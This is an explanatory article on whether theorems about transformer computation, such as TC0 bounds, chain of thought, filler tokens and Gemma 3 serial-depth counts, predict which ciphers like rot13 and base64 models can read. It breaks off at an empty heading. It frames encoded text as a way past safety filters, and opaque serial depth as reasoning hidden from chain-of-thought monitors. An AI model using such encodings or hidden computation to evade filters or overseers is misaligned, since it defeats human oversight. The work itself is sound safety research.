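# Can the computational limits of transformers predict which ciphers and encodings language models can read?

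## What a transformer can compute in one pass and with written steps

Large language models can read text in many forms besides plain writing. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "gur png fng ba gur zng" under rot13, which replaces every letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. In base64, a common way of packing data into printable characters, the same sentence is "dGhlIGNhdCBzYXQgb24gdGhlIG1hdA==". A reader can decode each rot13 letter on its own by applying the shift. Base64 takes a little more work, because each original letter depends on two neighbouring characters and their position within a group of four. In other schemes, every letter depends on everything that came before it. The question is what a model has to compute to read each of these, and whether some of them require more computation than the model can do.

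This matters for safety because models can often read forms of text that their safety training and filters did not cover. A filter is a separate system that checks a model's input or output for harmful content and usually needs less compute than the model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a design simple enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about what it can compute. Some theorems cover transformers that answer immediately, and others cover transformers that write intermediate steps first. If these results carry over to decoding, they should predict which encodings a model can read and whether it needs written steps to do so.

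From here on, an encoding means a public, fixed rule for rewriting text that needs no secret to undo, such as base64. A cipher is a rule that depends on a key, which selects one version of the cipher. Rot13 is a shift cipher with the key set to 13.

### Four ways of decoding

A language model works in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again on the result, repeating until the answer is complete. This loop lets a model decode a message in ways that place very different demands on it.

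In single-pass reading, the model acts on the meaning of the encoded text without first writing out the decoded text. For example, a user asks in rot13 for the capital of France, and the first word of the reply is "Paris". In transcription, the model writes the decoded text directly, token by token, with no other working. In chain-of-thought decoding, the model can write a chain of thought, which is any intermediate text that it can read back before it answers. It might write a line for each letter, for instance ("g becomes t, u becomes h"). In tool-assisted decoding, the model writes and runs code that does the decoding. An encoding is reachable for a given model in one of these four ways if the model reliably decodes it that way.

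Transcription does not test a single forward pass, though it seems a natural test of whether a model can read an encoding. By the time the model writes the twentieth token of the plaintext, its input already contains the first nineteen, and it has had twenty passes. Only single-pass reading tests one pass, and strictly speaking only the first token of the answer counts, since later tokens can build on it. The test also works only if the model's reasoning mode is off, because otherwise the model may have decoded the whole message in its chain of thought before the visible answer starts.

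### Inside a forward pass

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the standard formal picture. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that records which token it is and where it stands in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. First comes attention, which moves information between positions: for position i the layer computes a score against every position j up to i, turns the scores into weights α that add up to 1, and forms the weighted average

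y_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where v_j is a vector derived from position j. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

Each layer applies these operations to all positions in parallel, and the number of layers is the same for a short text as for a long one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a longer input making the computation wider but not deeper. The computation gets deeper only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input.

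### Circuits, and how hard a problem is in parallel

Circuit complexity is the branch of mathematics that fits this picture. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that each take in bits and output one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of sequential steps it needs when gates run in parallel wherever possible. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

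AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists adding two long binary numbers among the operations in AC0. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it along. A circuit can check this condition for all columns at the same time, instead of working from right to left.

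TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, so it can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test for "at least k ones", and one row of such gates tests every k at once. The string has exactly k ones if "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false. The circuit then checks whether this holds for any odd k. For a million bits, the circuit is very wide but only four gates deep.

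NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. The usual example is finding the value of a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), which comes to 1. If the formula is well balanced, a circuit can combine values in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so a thousand constants take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but any growth rules this method out for a circuit of constant depth. Chiang notes that transformers can check in one pass that the brackets of such a formula match, whereas finding its value is NC1-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in NC1.

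Polynomial time, or P, contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of n, even if each step has to wait for the one before it. One example is deciding whether a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. A computer can do this quickly by applying the rules until they produce no new facts. But the problem is among the hardest in P to solve in parallel, because applying one rule may require a fact that another rule has to produce first.

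In symbols, AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P. Only the first of these inclusions has been proved strict. Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, at any fixed depth, AND/OR/NOT circuits for parity need more than polynomially many gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that whether TC0 equals P is open. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller even than NC1, but they are a long way from a proof. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), no one has yet shown that any explicit function needs circuits of more than polynomial size even when the circuits are just two gates deep and made of threshold gates (a weighted kind of majority gate). *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving such a bound for TC0 in general as a central open problem. So a claim that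 some cipher lies beyond TC0 nearly always comes with the condition "unless TC0 equals NC1", or a similar one.

All of these classes consist of yes-or-no questions. Decoding can be broken into such questions one letter at a time, such as whether the seventh letter of the original is an e. For rot13, the answer depends on only one letter of the ciphertext and can be looked up in a small fixed table, so rot13 is well within AC0.

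### Why one pass stays within TC0

The central theorem about single passes is an upper bound. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and uses a number of bits proportional to log n to store each value (logarithmic precision), then every problem it can decide in one forward pass is in TC0. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved this in 2023 for the softmax attention that real models use. Chiang strengthened the result by showing that it holds even with polynomially many bits per value.

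The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. A layer multiplies vectors by weight matrices, takes inner products to get the attention scores, applies an exponential, adds up n terms, divides, and applies the feed-forward network. Adding or comparing two numbers needs only AND, OR and NOT gates. Multiplication, division and the sum of n numbers also need majority gates but can be done in constant depth, and the first terms of a Taylor series approximate the exponential. Every position gets its own copies of these circuits, side by side, which adds gates but no depth. If one layer has depth c, a stack of L layers has depth cL. Neither c nor L depends on the length of the text, so the whole stack has constant depth, as TC0 requires.

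Chiang assumes that the sum inside attention is computed exactly and rounded once at the end, but actual hardware rounds after each addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this more realistic case. It proves a tighter limit when the number of bits is constant, with one pass staying within AC0. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to two running totals and rounding never reverses their order. Adding the same numbers repeatedly can therefore push a total up or down until it stops changing, but it cannot make the total cycle, which would be necessary to keep track of odd and even. For fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision, the paper again gets the TC0 limit. It leaves open the case of floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision and rounding at every step.

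Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of input length, so strictly speaking the AC0 result applies to them and they cannot count. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) explains why theorists still mostly prefer to assume logarithmic precision. Counting relies on spreading attention evenly, with weight 1/n on each of n positions, and with a fixed number of bits, 1/n rounds to zero once the input is long enough. At the lengths people use in practice, transformers have enough precision to avoid this. The AC0 ceiling is asymptotic, meaning that it describes inputs that grow without limit, and it may not apply to inputs of practical length. The TC0 ceiling is asymptotic too, and this becomes a pressing problem once the model has a specific number of layers.

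Conversely, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 in a single pass, provided that its vectors can grow polynomially with the input length n and that each input length can have its own network. An actual language model uses the same vector length and weights for all inputs, so TC0 is only an upper bound on what it can compute in one pass.

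### What written steps add

When a model writes T tokens before it answers, the network stays the same, but a result from the top layer re-enters the bottom layer as a new input and passes through every layer again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The T tokens therefore give T passes that can build on one another.

The tokens in a chain of thought must contain the intermediate work, because running the model for longer does not help by itself. He and colleagues proved that replacing a chain of thought with filler, or with a restatement of the question, reduces the model's accuracy to the best that any constant-depth TC0 circuit can reach on the task. They also erased the chains of thought of openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy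 fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The computational power that a chain of thought adds depends on its length relative to the input. Li and colleagues showed that a number of steps proportional to log n adds almost nothing, since the model remains in AC0 at constant precision and in TC0 at logarithmic precision with fixed-point numbers. Suppose that the input has a thousand symbols and the model writes ten tokens of one bit each. Only 1,024 different chains are possible, so a circuit can have a branch for each one. The branches check in parallel whether their chain is the one the model would have written, and the circuit takes its answer from the branch that passes. This hardly changes the circuit's depth. With a thousand written bits, the number of possible chains has more than three hundred digits, which is too many for a circuit to have a branch for each.

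Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extended the argument to somewhat longer chains. They cut a chain of (log n)^k steps into blocks of log n steps and flattened each block in the same way, which leaves a circuit of depth about (log n)^(k−1). Their paper also explains that a chain of thought evaluates a circuit one gate at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the circuit's size rather than its depth. A wide, shallow computation can therefore be easy to do in one pass but take many written steps.

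Transformers can do more when the number of written steps is proportional to n. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. The regular languages are the sets of strings these machines can recognise. Simulating some automata, such as one that tracks shuffles of five objects, is NC1-complete, so no single pass can do it at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. If the model writes one token per symbol, it can record the current state, and each pass only has to combine the last state with the next symbol. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that linearly many steps suffice for every regular language. Li and colleagues proved the same for transformers with constant precision and vectors whose length grows as log n.

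Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many written steps solve exactly the problems in P. Their construction simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which has a set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A transformer has no tape, so each written token records one step of the machine, including what the head wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all past movements to get the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and reads off what it wrote. Attention can do this within a fixed number of layers. A Turing machine can in turn reproduce t written tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the input length, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens can't solve problems outside P.

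These constructions assume a transformer that differs slightly from the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal let an attention head average evenly over its top-scoring positions, forbid a position from attending to itself, and let a layer normalise a chosen part of its input instead of the whole. The upper limits on what a transformer can compute with written steps hold without these assumptions. More important for decoding, a construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

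One recent theorem does not depend on the unproved conjectures. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) showed that for any reasonable number of steps r(n), with r(n) at least n, and any ε > 0, a model allowed r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that a model allowed r(n) steps cannot. For instance, a model can solve some problems with about n^1.01 written steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. A model that answers at once uses even fewer steps, so some problems in P require written steps even if the conjectures about TC0 are false. But the proof gives no natural example of such a problem, so the analysis of any particular cipher still has to rely on TC0 and its conjectures.

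The same results indicate when transcription will be enough. In transcription, a model writes only the plaintext. If the next step of a cipher depends on the letter just decoded, transcription supplies that letter. If it depends on an internal state that the model cannot quickly work out from the ciphertext and the plaintext so far, transcription gives little help, and the model has to write the state down in a chain of thought.

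### The simple prediction

This suggests that a model can read encoded or enciphered text in a single pass if the decoder, the function from the encoded text (and the key, if there is one) to the original, is in TC0. If the decoder needs more depth, the model would need written steps, about as many as the decoder has operations.

The two halves of this rule do not have equal support. If decoding requires computation beyond TC0, a transformer provably cannot do it in a single pass, given the usual conjectures, but the proof covers only long enough inputs and only the worst case. The worst-case limit matters, as He and colleagues stress, because a constant-depth circuit may fail to solve a problem in full and still get all but a vanishing share of the inputs right. Ordinary English also leaves room for guessing, since a reader can often understand a sentence from half its letters.

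No theorem guarantees that a transformer can read a cipher in one pass if the cipher's decoder is in TC0, and there is direct evidence against the general claim that transformers can do in one pass whatever TC0 permits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one pass, including TC0. Part of the study tested five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, on 17 tasks such as taking a majority vote, retrieving an item from a list and matching brackets. A task counted as solved if at least one model scored above 90 per cent on inputs of size 128, in most cases after a correction for guessing. The models solved two of the 15 tasks that TC0 permits and failed both of the tasks it rules out, so TC0 predicted four of the 17 results correctly.

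Altabaa and colleagues found that, across all seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Even a correct prediction of "hard" can be right for the wrong reason. For example, small transformers that they trained on parity could not fit the training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was learning rather than a lack of depth.

Unlike these tasks, rot13 and base64 have appeared on the internet for decades, so a model may have had many chances to learn them, which may favour the rule. The rule is still testable. If capable models cannot use a decoder in TC0 in a single pass, that would count against its first half. If a model can read a cipher with a long chain of dependent steps in a single pass, that would count against its second half.

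## From theorems to a model of fixed size: Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5

The TC0 bound on a single forward pass concerns inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Real models have a few dozen layers, and an encoded message may be only a few hundred letters long. At that size, the distinction between constant depth and slowly growing depth can stop mattering. A computation that needs log n rounds takes about ten rounds for a thousand letters, and a model with 60 layers may have room for all ten. Predicting whether a particular model can read a particular cipher would require knowing how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass and how many decoding the cipher takes.

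### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), at Google DeepMind, have come closest to counting a model's steps, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down where a monitor could read it. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. In an ordinary transformer they treat every token as interpretable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

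They measure depth with circuits whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of two, or apply a function such as an exponential to one number. Each gate takes one step. Adding n numbers takes log2 n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. The size limit rules out a lookup table with an entry for every possible input.

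Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (1 step), so the layer takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), so that layer takes 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU, so it takes 3. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

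They then did the same for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, the longest path through one layer has 165 steps plus 2 log2 T. Four rounds of normalisation, which rescale the vectors, take 76 of the 165. Attention takes 55, the feed-forward network 32, and two additions the last 2. Attention also sums over all the tokens twice, once to make its weights sum to 1 and once to form the weighted average, which adds the 2 log2 T. In 52 of the 62 layers, attention covers only a fixed window of tokens, so the length of the prompt affects just the other ten layers, and 10 × 2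 gives the 20 in the formula. At the full context of 128,000 tokens, log2 T rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662. At 1,024 tokens the total is 11,522, so making the prompt more than a hundred times longer adds about one per cent.

These figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that a model can run a given cipher. The bound for Gemma 3 27B is more than 11,000, but that doesn't mean the model can run a decoder that needs 500 steps in a row. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the depth of one circuit, which follows the network's own operations. The true depth could be much lower. They also wrote a program that counts depth automatically from a model's code but misses some ways of saving steps, and it gives 14,856 for the same model.

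Even an exact figure for depth would not show that a model can read a cipher, because most of the model's steps cannot be redirected to deciphering. They are fixed arithmetic, such as normalising vectors and adding up thousands of products, done in the same order for every prompt. Depth also does not consistently increase with model size. The program gives a depth of 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token, compared with 5,728 for the smallest Gemma.

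An upper bound can only rule ciphers out. If every circuit of reasonable size for decoding a cipher needed more than 11,662 steps, Gemma 3 27B could not decode it in a single pass. But this requires a proof that no circuit of reasonable size can do it in fewer steps, and the number of steps in a textbook description is a poor guide. For example, computing the parity of a million bits takes a million steps one bit at a time, but only about twenty if a circuit combines the bits in pairs.

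### A lower bound without conjectures

A different kind of theorem identifies a task that a given number of layers cannot do. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved one for a task called sequential function composition. The prompt contains L lookup tables f_1 to f_L and a query with parts w_1 to w_L. The model looks up w_1 in the first table to get a value i_1. From then on, it looks up the latest value in the next table, together with the next part of the query:

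i_k = f_k(w_k, i_(k−1)) for every k from 2 to L

The answer is the last value, i_L. Each lookup gives the position to read in the next table, much as in a cipher where each decoded letter determines how to decode the next one.

The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, starting with the one used last, and ends with the query. Tokens in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so the tokens of that first-listed table can't use the information that determines which of its entries will matter.

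Suppose that a model has L layers, and that each layer has H attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Each head produces a vector of d numbers with p bits each. The product H·d·p is then roughly the amount of information, in bits, that one position can collect from the rest of the text in one layer. Chen and colleagues proved that the model cannot solve L-step composition on a prompt of n tokens whenever

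H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

as long as L is no larger than about log log n.

The proof treats each stretch of the prompt as a player in a game. The players exchange messages for L rounds, one per layer, and H·d·p limits the length of the messages. If the messages are too short, at least two versions of the last table require different answers but produce the same messages. The player who has to answer cannot tell these versions apart, so it gets at least one wrong.

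This argument does not depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1. Unlike the hierarchy theorem of Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, it also gives an explicit task that benefits from written steps. A small model can solve the task with L + 1 layers, or with a single layer if it writes down the L intermediate results. However, the proof relies on the reversed order of the tables, whereas a ciphertext normally runs in the order in which a reader decodes it.

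The formula can be applied to a real model. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers with 28 heads each. Each head produces 128 numbers of 16 bits, so H·d·p = 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Solving the inequality for n gives

n ≥ 57,344^(2^(4 × 28)) = 57,344^(2^112)

Since 2^112 is about 5 × 10^33, the shortest prompt that the theorem covers has about 10^(10^34) tokens, as Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. Written out, that number has more than 10^34 digits. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the threshold is about 10^(10^78) tokens.

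The thresholds are so large because each extra layer multiplies the exponent by 16. Even with one layer and the same heads, the threshold would be about 10^76 tokens. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives a much sharper bound for a single attention layer. Such a layer cannot reliably compose two functions once n log n > H(d + 1)p, where n is now the number of items the functions act on and d is the length of the model's full vectors. With Qwen-2.5-7B's dimensions, the bound takes effect at around 100,000 items, which could fit in a very long prompt. But Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and no one has proved a comparably sharp bound for that many.

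For models of this size, the upper bound is too loose to show what a single pass can do, and the lower bound applies only to prompts that could never exist. Experiments are needed to determine whether serial depth matters at ordinary prompt lengths.

### Serial depth on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush tested whether writing out steps helps models more on tasks that need longer chains of dependent steps. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, none of which reasons in hidden text before answering. The five benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic), MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions).

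In one condition, the models had to answer directly, with at most 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval. In the other, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Kurtulush ran 800 questions from each benchmark, except HumanEval, which has only 164. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
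|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 74.4 → 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 → 73.6 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 51.8 → 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 → 93.8 | 31.9 → 87.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 94.5 → 95.2 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written steps added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks and between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush had also predicted that written steps might lower scores on MMLU and ARC by adding noise to questions that a single pass can handle, but they did not. An earlier draft had reported such harm, but its scoring program took the first capital letter in a response as the answer, and responses that went through the options one by one usually began with A.

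Comparing problems within each mathematics benchmark is more informative, because the type of problem stays roughly the same. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered GSM8K problems directly, it got 54% right if the solution took one to three steps, 18% if it took four to six, and 7% if it took seven or more, although the last group had only 14 problems. With written reasoning, its accuracy stayed above 91% in every group. On MATH, where Kurtulush estimated depth from the number of equations, direct accuracy fell from 46% in the shallowest group to 15% in the deepest, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed between 82% and 89%.

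When Kurtulush repeated the mathematics test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps their arithmetic structure, written steps still added 60 to 65 points. Memorised answers therefore do not explain the gain. The lack of a gain on MMLU and ARC is harder to interpret, because both benchmarks have been public for years and the models may have seen the questions in training. The models also scored so high on ARC without written steps that they had little room to improve.

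The labels are also a problem. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark a type of computation, then had another model, Gemma 2 27B, label the questions one by one. The two methods agreed on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC questions and 4.3% of HumanEval questions. Overall, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29, below the target of 0.7 that Kurtulush had set in advance. Kurtulush argues that the depth assigned to each benchmark matters more than the exact type of computation. That is reasonable for the mathematics problems, where one can count the steps, but less so for MMLU and ARC, where every question received a depth of one by default. The drop of almost 29 points for Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval remains unexplained.

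The most important caveat for ciphers is that the two conditions differed in computation as well as depth. A model that writes 2,000 tokens does far more computation than one that writes 32, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and computation. Separating them would require giving a model more computation without letting it write anything useful.

### Filler tokens

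Filler tokens are tokens with no content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. The model does more computation because it processes them too, but they contain no intermediate results.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviewed early tests and noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. Later models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 fairly easy competition problems and required it to answer immediately with a number. It got 45% right, and 51% when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Three hundred words of dummy Latin text worked just as well, and so did stating the problem five times.

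The effect varied between models. On generated arithmetic problems, adding a count to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% and had no measurable effect on GPT-4.1's. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Very long filler often reduced the gains. Greenblatt also points out that the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler may help only with arithmetic.

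Greenblatt also let Opus 4.5 reason in writing on the competition problems, with up to 12,000 tokens, and it solved 91% of them. Filler raised accuracy by 6 points, while written reasoning raised it by about 45. The amounts of text were very different, but filler had stopped helping long before 12,000 tokens. Accuracy was 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems therefore seems to come from the content of what the model writes.

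Filler is so limited because it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom the way a written step does. A filler token is the same whatever the model has computed. The route from the question to the answer therefore still passes through each layer only once, though filler lets the model do more work in parallel by adding positions at every layer.

By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, lengthening a prompt from 100 to 400 tokens adds 40 steps, or about a third of one per cent, to the bound for Gemma 3 27B. This is consistent with the asymptotic theory. Pfau and colleagues explain that a model with polynomially many filler tokens stays within TC0, because the equivalent circuit gets wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) then proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with slightly idealised attention and polynomially many filler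 tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Filler can therefore make up for a lack of width, at least if training finds the right weights. To solve problems outside TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal had to repeat some layers more times as the input grew.

One of the tasks that Pfau and colleagues used to study filler is close to a cipher. The model received a list of numbers with every digit shifted by some offset, followed by a symbol that acted as a key, showing which of ten sets of offsets applied. It then had to count the pairs of original numbers that added up to zero, digit by digit. Because the key came last, the model could not undo the shifts as it read the numbers. Filler after the key gave it positions where it could use both the key and the numbers. A small transformer trained on this task reached 94% accuracy with filler and failed without it. For single-pass reading, this suggests that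 the order of key and ciphertext matters, and that repeating the ciphertext after the key may help. But filler cannot help in this way when each step depends on the result of the one before, and Pfau and colleagues found that their models learned to use filler only with specially designed training data.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when they process filler. In one task, the prompt gave the value of one variable in a short chain of equations, and the model had to use it to find a second variable and then compute the answer from that. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers then translated the vectors in DeepSeek's layers into the tokens they most resembled, to find where each intermediate value appeared. Without filler,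 the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the position of the answer. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

So filler can improve performance on a chain of dependent steps if the chain is short enough to fit into the model's layers. Brauer and colleagues caution that their comparison with written reasoning is visual and covers one task, so it does not prove that the model uses different algorithms in the two cases.

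### Errors that accumulate

A model with enough depth for a cipher can still fail to read it, because it also has to get each step right. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, treats exactness as a separate barrier from depth. Neural networks are good at learning functions that change smoothly, but the rules of arithmetic and symbol manipulation have sharp jumps. In a sum, for example, changing one digit from 4 to 5 can trigger a carry that changes every digit to its left. Decoding is similar because there is no useful halfway point between two letters.

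If each step succeeds with probability q, and the steps are independent, then the probability that all n steps succeed is

q^n

The chance of decoding a whole message correctly falls quickly as the message gets longer. A model that decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time gets a 100-letter message completely right only 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per letter, it succeeds on 90% of 100-letter messages but only 37% of 1,000-letter messages. To get 1,000 letters right 90% of the time, it can make only about one error per 10,000 letters.

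Writing out intermediate steps overcomes a model's lack of depth, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a trained model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete a 500-step procedure without error about 61% of the time. Running code avoids most of this problem, because the computer carries out the steps exactly and the model only has to write a correct program.

The formula q^n is a simplification. Some messages are harder than others, so errors tend to cluster, which makes the probability of a perfect result higher than q^n for the same average accuracy. A model may also correct a decoded word that is not English. And a perfect result is not always necessary. One mistake spoils only one letter if the cipher treats each letter separately, though it can ruin everything after it if each letter depends on the previous ones.

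Lack of depth and accumulating errors can both make a model do worse on longer problems, and Kurtulush's results do not clearly separate them. On MATH, Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell by about 30% from each depth group to the next, a steady decline that accumulating errors might cause. On GSM8K, it held at 54% up to three steps and then dropped to 18%, which looks more like a model running out of depth. The depth labels are too rough to show which explanation is right. Ciphers such as rot13 allow a cleaner test, because longer messages don't require deeper decoding. Every letter takes the same single lookup, so if a model makes more mistakes on longer rot13 messages, a lack of depth in the decoding cannot be the reason.

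## Shift ciphers such as rot13

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The size of the shift is the key. A shift of 26 changes nothing, so there are 25 useful shifts, usually called rot1 to rot25. To decode "Uryyb" in rot13, a reader moves each letter back thirteen places. U becomes H, r becomes e, each y becomes l, and b wraps round past a to become o, which gives "Hello".

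With the letters numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, an encoded letter c and a shift of k, the original letter is

(c − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The U in "Uryyb" is number 20, and 20 − 13 = 7, which is H.

A decoder can replace this arithmetic with a table of 26 entries, one for each letter, and look up every letter of the message at the same time. A different shift changes the entries but not the size of the table or the number of steps. If the key comes with the message, a table of 25 × 26 = 650 entries covers every case. All 25 shifts therefore have the same very low circuit depth, and a model would find them equally easy to read if depth alone decided what it can read.

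### Common and rare shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They enciphered 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt gave the shift and one example sentence with its enciphered form. The models then had to transcribe the enciphered sentence, writing out the decoded text directly.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot1, 76% in rot3 and 51% in rot13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on rot2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot13 and zero on every other shift.

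The circuits for rot2 and rot3 have the same properties, but people write about rot3 far more often. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, for documents that mention particular shifts. The three most common were 1, 3 and 13, and rot13 was about 60 times as common as rot2. Rot1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used rot3, and internet forums use rot13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

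These counts are a rough guide to what GPT-4 saw in training. They include every document that mentions a shift, even if it contains no enciphered text, and they come from C4 because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. They also don't fully match GPT-4's scores. Rot13 is by far the most common shift, but GPT-4 did better on rot1 and rot3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the type of document may matter. Rot13 appears mostly on forums, while rot1 and rot3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, and GPT-4's training data may have contained these two kinds of document in different proportions from C4.

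Even so, the result clearly contradicts the simple prediction that a model can read anything with a decoder in TC0. GPT-4 could transcribe the text, which is easier than reading it in a single pass, but it still failed on 22 ciphers that a 26-entry table can decode. Training apparently did not produce those tables for the rare shifts.

### Likely and unlikely sentences

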